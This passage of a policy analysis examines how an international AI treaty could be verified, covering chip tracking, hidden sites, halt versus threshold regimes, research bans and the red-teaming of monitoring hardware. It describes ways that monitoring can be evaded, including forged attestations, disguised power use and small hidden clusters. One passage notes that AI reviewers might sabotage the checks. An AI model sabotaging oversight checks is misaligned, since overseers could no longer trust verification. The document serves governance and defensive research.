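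This is the largest deployment of chip location checks so far, but a treaty would need something different. Nvidia's description of the software lists attestation only for the company's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not for the H100. The program also runs on a server that the chip owner controls, and the results go to an American company. CSET recommends that a certified third party operate the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. In an agreement between the United States and China, both governments would have to trust that third party.

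### Chips that are already untracked

None of these measures covers chips that their owners have already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of data centres accounts for only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a treaty organisation with access to permits and sales records could locate many more chips.

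Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million chips to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If each matched an H100, a million chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven hours. They would also draw about 1,000 megawatts, so a state would have to spread them over many sites to avoid notice. Some of the missing chips were probably smuggled. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, though such estimates are uncertain because they extrapolate from cases investigators caught.

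Researchers differ on how many of these chips a treaty could recover. Koopmanschap and Barten expect states to declare most existing chips when they join, after which the Verifier would search for the rest and either monitor or dismantle them. This would work only if states could declare smuggled chips without losing them or facing penalties. Avellar and Grunewald are more pessimistic and write that diverted chips are hard to track or reclaim. Wasil and colleagues suggest retrofitting older chips or phasing them out, but both options require finding the chips first.

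The alternative to recovering hidden chips is to wait until they are too old to matter. They won't wear out quickly. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced only about 0.45 per cent a year, and at that rate 98 per cent would still work after five years. Newer chips could make them obsolete sooner. Petrie and Aarne estimate that older chips remain useful for frontier work for 2.7 to 3.9 years, which gives an idea of how long that might take.

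But that estimate assumes that frontier AI keeps advancing. If a treaty limits everyone else's training, hidden chips lose much less of their relative value, and better algorithms make them more dangerous in absolute terms. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, then after two years a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could train, in 90 days, a model that would take 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. Waiting for hidden chips to lose their value therefore suits an agreement that lets compliant states keep advancing under supervision better than one that holds AI development at a fixed level, which depends much more on finding the chips.

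## Verifying a full halt compared with verifying a threshold

A threshold agreement bans or regulates training runs above a stated size and leaves other AI work alone. A halt temporarily stops all development of more capable AI. An early treaty draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on development above a set amount of computation. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also sets numerical limits, but it amounts to a halt because its main limit is below the size of existing leading models and it restricts research as well as computing.

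### The MIRI draft

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. The rules for training depend on the size of the run:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must first submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list.
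- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned.
- Models that predate the agreement may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to be dangerous, and because algorithms will probably have improved before any agreement takes effect. As a precedent for a limit below what states already have, they cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which made its parties scrap dozens of warships. Under the proposed limit, people could keep using existing models.

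Within 120 days, states would have to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, but smaller groups of chips might have to move. States would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s, running efficiently in a fast 8-bit format, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

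States could also request up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, must approve each one by consensus. As written, this lets either country block an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side would then have to rely on its own intelligence services.

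### What inspectors have to establish

A switched-off data centre is much easier to check than a working one. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, by the figures in the previous section. If its meter reads 0.1 megawatts, at most about 100 chips can be running, provided the site has no other power supply. Inspectors can also seal the switchgear and count the chips. At a working site, the best energy accounting in Kimpson and colleagues' tests could still miss hidden work using 5.9 per cent of capacity, or about 590 chips at a site this size.

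Hidden sites are a bigger problem for verifying a halt than for verifying a threshold. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, exceeding a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year takes about 7,900 H100s, a cluster close to the size that satellites can find. Exceeding the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time takes about 80 H100s, which would fit in a shipping container.

| Problem | Halt with chips switched off | Halt with existing models running | Threshold |
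|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Confirm that the power is off and the chips are still there | Confirm that nobody is doing large-scale training or restricted research | Confirm the size of each training run |
| Secrets at risk | Number and location of chips | Users' requests and some code | Records of how developers train their best models |
| Hidden sites | Dozens of chips matter | Dozens of chips matter | Thousands of chips matter, at first |
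| Research | Restricted | Restricted | Free, so a given capability needs fewer chips each year |

### Restricting research

The MIRI draft restricts research because better algorithms would otherwise undo the limits on computing. It uses the same estimate as Scher and Thiergart, that the computation needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds a year. Some advances are more sudden. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

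The restrictions would cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across unmonitored sites, AI chip manufacturing, and faster or more efficient chip designs. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. A technical body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under monitoring.

Scher examined how states could verify such a ban, and cites evidence that this would be hard. Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing went into developing the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100-equivalents is half the computing power that anyone could keep unmonitored under the MIRI draft, and 10²¹ FLOP is a tenth of the amount at which a training run needs approval. Scher knows of no method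 that could reliably find all clusters this small.

The Verifier has a better chance of detecting a violation when someone tries to use the idea. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important show their full benefit only at scale. A violator without a large hidden data centre would have to test them at scale on monitored chips, where inspectors could compare the training code with the list of approved methods.

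Scher considers three kinds of violator. A state may run a secret project with its own data centres and excellent security. An established AI company is highly capable but generally obeys the law, and inspectors know where it is. Academics and other researchers with few resources may act out of conviction, but would probably make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach. Scher's 28 mechanisms fall into four groups:

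| Purpose | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, monitoring software on work devices, advance registration of research plans |
| Checking declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods, screening of what users ask models and what the models produce |
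| Preventing the spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research from being built or stolen, securing existing algorithms and data |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to work best against secret projects, and automated review of code and model use to work best in declared organisations. Some of the 28 measures are not ready, and some may prove undesirable. A few, such as education for researchers, encourage compliance but do not verify it.

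Criminalising frontier AI research would also deter people from doing it. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If algorithms improved in proportion to effort, a year's progress would take ten years at 10 per cent effort. But Scher calls the estimate speculative, and the people who carried on might include a state's best researchers working on the most promising ideas.

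### Research by AI systems

Scher expects that once AI systems are good enough at research, chips will be the only essential input, so a secret project will be harder to detect. A hidden data centre could then run both the experiments and the AI systems that design them. Small models might even do some of this work on consumer hardware.

Automation helps the Verifier on declared chips. A human researcher can think about a forbidden algorithm at home, but an AI researcher has to run on a chip, where a monitor can screen everything it reads and writes. AI reviewers could check far more code than human inspectors and report only the suspicious parts. The Verifier would still have to prove that the screening covered all the work and that nobody had tricked the reviewers. The AI reviewers might also sabotage the check.

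Automation also makes it riskier to leave existing models running during a halt. In August 2025 the MIRI drafters thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance AI research much, so a ban on training would address most of the danger. Once models can do that research, the Verifier has to monitor inference too. Scher suggests preventing such models from being developed, for example by limiting code to 5 per cent of the training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research ability. But evaluators can't yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

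### Privacy and scientific freedom

Many of these mechanisms would be intrusive even if everyone obeyed the rules. Researchers could face searches of their homes and computers, and undercover agents could offer them illegal jobs. They could have to work in secure offices where they can't bring a phone, and reviewers could stop them from publishing. The MIRI draft would forbid anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. To screen how people use models, software would read their conversations.

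Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The number of people affected depends on where states draw the line. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, but tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI.

The draft cites American nuclear law, which makes information about weapons design secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Courts have not settled whether that rule violates the right to free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped a case that might have brought the question to the Supreme Court. Nuclear weapons design is also a narrower subject than machine learning, which many other sciences use.

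The drafters acknowledge the risk of authoritarian abuse, but argue that an unrestricted race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a reasonable argument for preferring a halt to no agreement, but a weaker one for preferring it to a threshold agreement, which would also restrain the race without requiring governments to track researchers.

### How a pause becomes harder to hold

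Even if a halt froze algorithms completely, states could keep building data centres. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models what this does to an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind:

1. The follower makes about 81 per cent of its initial progress by picking up the leader's methods. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn from it, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up.
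2. In a mutual pause, the gap between their AI systems stays the same, but each country's computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later has more computing power and catches up sooner. After one year of the pause it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7.
3. The leader has to discover the project before it catches up. If monitoring would produce m findings a month on average, the chance of at least one within w months is 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ.
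4. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for a mutual pause, 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for a secret advance that goes unanswered. If the other side discovers the advance in time, the race resumes. Complying is then at least as good as cheating when mw ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or about 0.383.
5. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a pause, so m can be at most 0.056.
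6. The agreement therefore needs a window of at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to this level 18.9 months into the pause.

After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost each country more than the pause is worth to it. The date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
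| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The countries start equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and does not present the dates as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The baseline also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to detect and answer cheating by the leader, assumes no false alarms, and treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. The last assumption is doubtful because, in the same simulation, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause is overtaken but still becomes the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts.

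The mechanism is more persuasive than the date. Keeping monitoring affordable matters as much as making it work, since halving its cost adds more than a year. States could also limit growth in computing power. The MIRI draft lets the Executive Council cap annual chip production, and in Gan's model a complete freeze on computing power would stop the catch-up time from falling.

Deterrence may also be too modest a goal, because a government that thinks one successful secret project could cause human extinction would want a much higher chance of timely detection than deterrence requires. In the baseline, a 32 per cent chance is enough to deter a secret advance, and even the most monitoring that both countries would pay for gives only a 49 per cent chance at the start of the pause.

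### Switching off first

If verification isn't good enough, the MIRI draft requires chips to stay off, with inspectors or approved devices confirming it, until the technical body can be confident that nobody is misusing them. The draft estimates that secure monitoring features built into chips are still two to five years away. If rivals agreed to a halt today and insisted on strong assurance from the start, they would have to switch off many data centres.

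On this view, the purpose of verification research is to let data centres restart. Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar argument in *How to Catch a GPU*. They treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for chips in monitored facilities, and tools for checking workloads as a way to avoid one. Each working tool would let some services return, making the halt cheaper and easier for governments to maintain.

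Others think most data centres could keep running. The MIRI drafters themselves would allow services such as ChatGPT to continue running existing models if inspectors had continuous site access. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside staff and using many simple checks could make unapproved training extremely difficult to hide. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests quick technical measures, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes so that a training run can't save its progress. Its author guesses that these measures would take about a year to install and that developers would need at least another year to get around them, unless AI greatly sped up their research. That would give governments two years to develop something better.

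These proposals make a long shutdown look avoidable, but there is still some case for a short one. If the measures take a year to install, states need some other assurance in the meantime. Inspectors could provide it at some sites, while the largest training clusters, which could do the most damage, stayed off.

### The case for a threshold, and its weaknesses

A threshold agreement would be much less burdensome than a full halt. Companies could keep selling and improving their models below the limit, most scientists would notice little change, and inspectors could concentrate on large data centres. Governments also have experience with numerical limits. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The EU and California already use training computation to decide which AI models to regulate, although Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and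 Wang point out that enforcement of such rules still depends on companies' own reports.

More people may also agree to a limit than to a halt. The MIRI drafters accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and propose building up to the agreement in stages. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Pacing could mean much less than a halt.

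The main technical objection is that training size is a weak proxy for risk. Newer models can get better results by computing for longer when they answer a question, which adds nothing to their training total. A little extra training can also make an existing model more dangerous, which is why the MIRI draft sets a separate limit on it. The draft treats limiting what a model can do as preferable, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so its halt relies on the same proxy with a wider margin for error.

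Efficiency gains are a bigger problem for a threshold than for a halt, because research continues under a threshold. At the rate MIRI cites, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. A hidden site could then train it in a year with about 290 H100s instead of 7,900. States could accept that models below the limit will become more capable, in which case the agreement would slow AI development without capping it, or they could keep lowering the limit. To hold capability constant, they would have to lower a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁴, the level in the MIRI draft, in a little over four years. Inspectors would then have to find sites as small as those that matter under a halt.

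## Funding, red-teaming and joint US-China work

Inspectors enforcing either a halt or a threshold would need equipment that mostly exists only as prototypes and specifications. Baker and colleagues therefore list organisational problems as well as technical ones. Someone has to fund the research, data centres have to try the tools on real work, and skilled outsiders have to attack them (red-teaming). They suggest funding from government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US military's research agency. Companies could volunteer to host pilots. The attackers could come from companies, intelligence agencies or a contest run by NIST, the American standards agency.

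The list implies building and piloting a prototype first, then red-teaming it, and only then manufacturing it in quantity. A pilot gives red-teamers a complete system to attack, including the connections between its parts, which paper designs tend to leave vague. Red-teaming has to come before mass production because a software update can't repair a flaw in a chip. If chipmakers need one to four years to add a guarantee processor to their designs, as Petrie and Aarne estimate, fixing a flaw found after deployment could take that long again.

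### Who pays

Known funding is small. FlexHEG research received $4.1 million in 2024, and a funding programme for hardware mechanisms announced in 2025 expected to spend $2 million to $10 million. The 2024 figure is slightly more than the US government committed over five years to the zero-knowledge warhead test, but less than 3 per cent of what the IAEA spent on safeguards in 2022.

More funders appeared in 2026, though they have said little about amounts. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI of a meeting it co-hosted in May, lists several programmes. The workshop's organisers offered quick research grants. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, ran an incubator for people wanting to start or join organisations in the field. IFP asked for proposals on verification and evaluation, and promised the winners help finding a team and further funding,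 as well as $10,000 each, the only sum in the list.

Most of this money comes from philanthropy. Companies have a motive to fund research on proving which model is running. A developer can use such a proof to detect tampering by its own staff, and a customer can use it to confirm that a model is the one outside evaluators tested. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a particular set of weights. Participants at the workshop thought a solution would be commercially useful and achievable with current methods. But a company that trusts its chip supplier has no reason to pay for protection against that supplier, so the treaty-specific parts of the agenda will probably continue to depend on philanthropists and governments.

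### Workshops and shared equipment

The workshop of 17 May 2026 drew more than 100 researchers and engineers. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held it alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. That helped bring in specialists who don't usually think about treaties, including academics who work on detecting physical tampering and on mathematical proofs that software has no flaws. An earlier meeting, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, drew around 40 people. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes that meeting as the first AI treaty verification workshop of its kind.

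Researchers have also begun to share hardware. The H200 on which Kimpson measured supply current belongs to a test set-up hosted by the engineering firm Amodo, and Kimpson has published the recordings. In its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, the start-up Lucid Computing offers qualified researchers free space in a data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their findings. So far, the offer is limited to one cabinet with room for monitoring equipment, and Lucid doesn't guarantee any AI chips.

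Amodo is also building its own pilot, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The pilot uses network taps and DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' test for re-run outputs, on a rack of H200s. If it works, it will combine two methods that researchers have so far mostly studied separately.

### What independent attackers have tested

Outsiders have attacked some of the components that verification would use, and they have often succeeded:

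| Tool | Who has attacked it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing on server processors | Academic researchers | They extracted attestation keys with cheap equipment |
| Proof-of-learning | Other researchers | They forged proofs that passed |
| Tamper-responsive boxes for cryptographic keys | Outside researchers | They broke an older model, but nobody has publicly broken the four top-rated ones |
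| Power classifiers | Mainly their own designers | Some disguises got through |
| Re-running inference | Researchers, in simulation | Small leaks got through |
| Secure Gateway Device and FlexHEG | Nobody | No complete device exists to attack |

Tests by a tool's designers are useful, but designers tend to try the attacks they have already thought of. Kimpson's simulated operator, for example, never adjusted its disguises in response to the detector.

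An independent test of a complete system is in preparation. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute that runs its own clusters. Lucid will fit monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight H100s, which will carry on with their ordinary work. The equipment is meant to support claims about where the chips are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded.

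Lucid builds and repairs the system, and the institute decides how to attack it. Lucid won't see the test plan in advance. The two sides agree on publication rules before testing begins, and will publish the results even if the system fails. The attackers will try to swap the memory that holds firmware, forge attestations, falsify power readings, smuggle data over the network and tamper with the hardware. Because the institute operates the cluster, the attackers will have the equipment in their own building, much like a Prover would.

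Lucid aims to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10 per cent. At a site with 10,000 H100s, 10 per cent of a month's chip time is 720,000 chip-hours, enough for a run of about 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A Prover who could push all the error in one direction could hide a run of that size every month. Lucid says the system is not good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

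The project will also test only some of the tools. Lucid cites a progress report in which Amodo finds that the algorithms for re-running work (recomputation) have advanced a lot, but most of what is needed to make them into a usable system has not. Amodo grades the security of the recomputation servers, tap installation and the physical security of sites as "not on track", and says red-teaming of recomputation has not started. Lucid hopes to have a version ready for red-teaming within the 18 months.

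Even a successful test would leave out the strongest attackers. Only an intelligence agency could show what an operation like the one described in the SL5 standard can do. But an agency that found a flaw in a monitoring device could keep it secret instead of reporting it, then use it later to cheat or to spy through the device.

### Equipment from the other side

That suspicion is one reason a government may reject a tool its rival built, even if it performs well in tests. As with the warhead detectors, the Prover fears leaks and the Verifier fears false results. Good results from tests run by the builder's allies do little to reassure the other side.

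According to *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum essay, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, despite decades of arms control talks. Each was willing to trust its own domestic chips but feared that the other's spies would plant something in a shared design. The essay concludes that mutually trusted AI chips will be very hard to achieve and proposes monitoring the perimeter of a data centre instead. Cankaya's designs for MIRI start from the same judgement about chips. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya asks specialists in security, engineering and diplomacy to point out errors in the draft, which can reveal some flaws before anyone builds the hardware.

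Participants at the May workshop suggested open designs for sensors, and Petrie and Aarne suggest the same for guarantee processors. But most of the tools in this field come from researchers in the United States and allied countries. Chinese engineers who had no part in choosing a design may reasonably suspect that it suits American hardware, or that American agencies have studied its weaknesses for longer. Britain and Norway dealt with a milder version of this problem by designing their information barrier together.

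### Joint research

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how joint research could backfire by advancing dangerous capabilities, exposing sensitive information or giving a partner an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that verification mechanisms may be among the more suitable subjects for cooperation. Red-teaming seems to me the riskiest part of that subject, since a method for defeating a chip's sealed area is also a method for stealing the model weights inside it.

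 Joint work could therefore begin with simple parts, such as power meters and optical splitters, which reveal little about how to attack a chip.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) is itself an example of cooperation, since its twelve authors include Chinese, American and European researchers. It turns broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, then discusses three complementary ways to check them, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. On a natural reading, oversight means inspectors and auditors, proof means cryptographic evidence about a computation, and infrastructure means chips, taps and meters. The division is useful to negotiators because each approach requires a different concession, whether admitting people, disclosing evidence or accepting equipment.

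Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools through research that both trust. They are cautious about how soon this could lead to an agreement. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements that both countries accept will take more research and testing, as well as talks with public authorities and industry.

Panda and McKeon propose an expert verification exchange between the nuclear and AI communities. They think AI researchers are doing badly needed technical work but may struggle to turn it into diplomatic agreements and durable institutions, which people from the nuclear field have experience doing. The exchange would be cheap and wouldn't need a treaty, but settling whose equipment to trust would still require engineers from both rival states.

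### Political will and government demand

If politics is the main obstacle, as Panda and McKeon argue it was for nuclear verification, more money for prototypes may achieve little. Harack and colleagues reply that investing in verification now can widen the political options later. These claims can both be true, because a government without tested tools can't seriously consider an agreement that depends on them, but having the tools doesn't give it a reason to sign. The objection is stronger against paying for mass production before anyone wants a treaty than against pilots and red-teaming, which cost far less and take time that a crisis may not allow.

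Some demand now comes from inside the industry. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the July 2026 call for tools to pace automated AI research. The signatories aren't yet asking any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they don't want a pause but want to be able to have one.

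Neither the planned US-China government dialogue on AI nor the Chip Security Act, a US bill, requires the two states to verify each other's compliance. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had issued no matching statement. The bill would make the United States check on buyers of its chips. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which it describes as modest and pragmatic.

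This leaves engineers guessing which rule their tools will have to check. Amodo and Lucid both ask governments and companies to tell them which claims matter most. Amodo's examples include claims that a cluster runs only inference, that a model has passed agreed tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. The choice affects what engineers should build, because a detector that flags any training would be useful under a halt but would go off constantly under a treaty that allowed training below a threshold.
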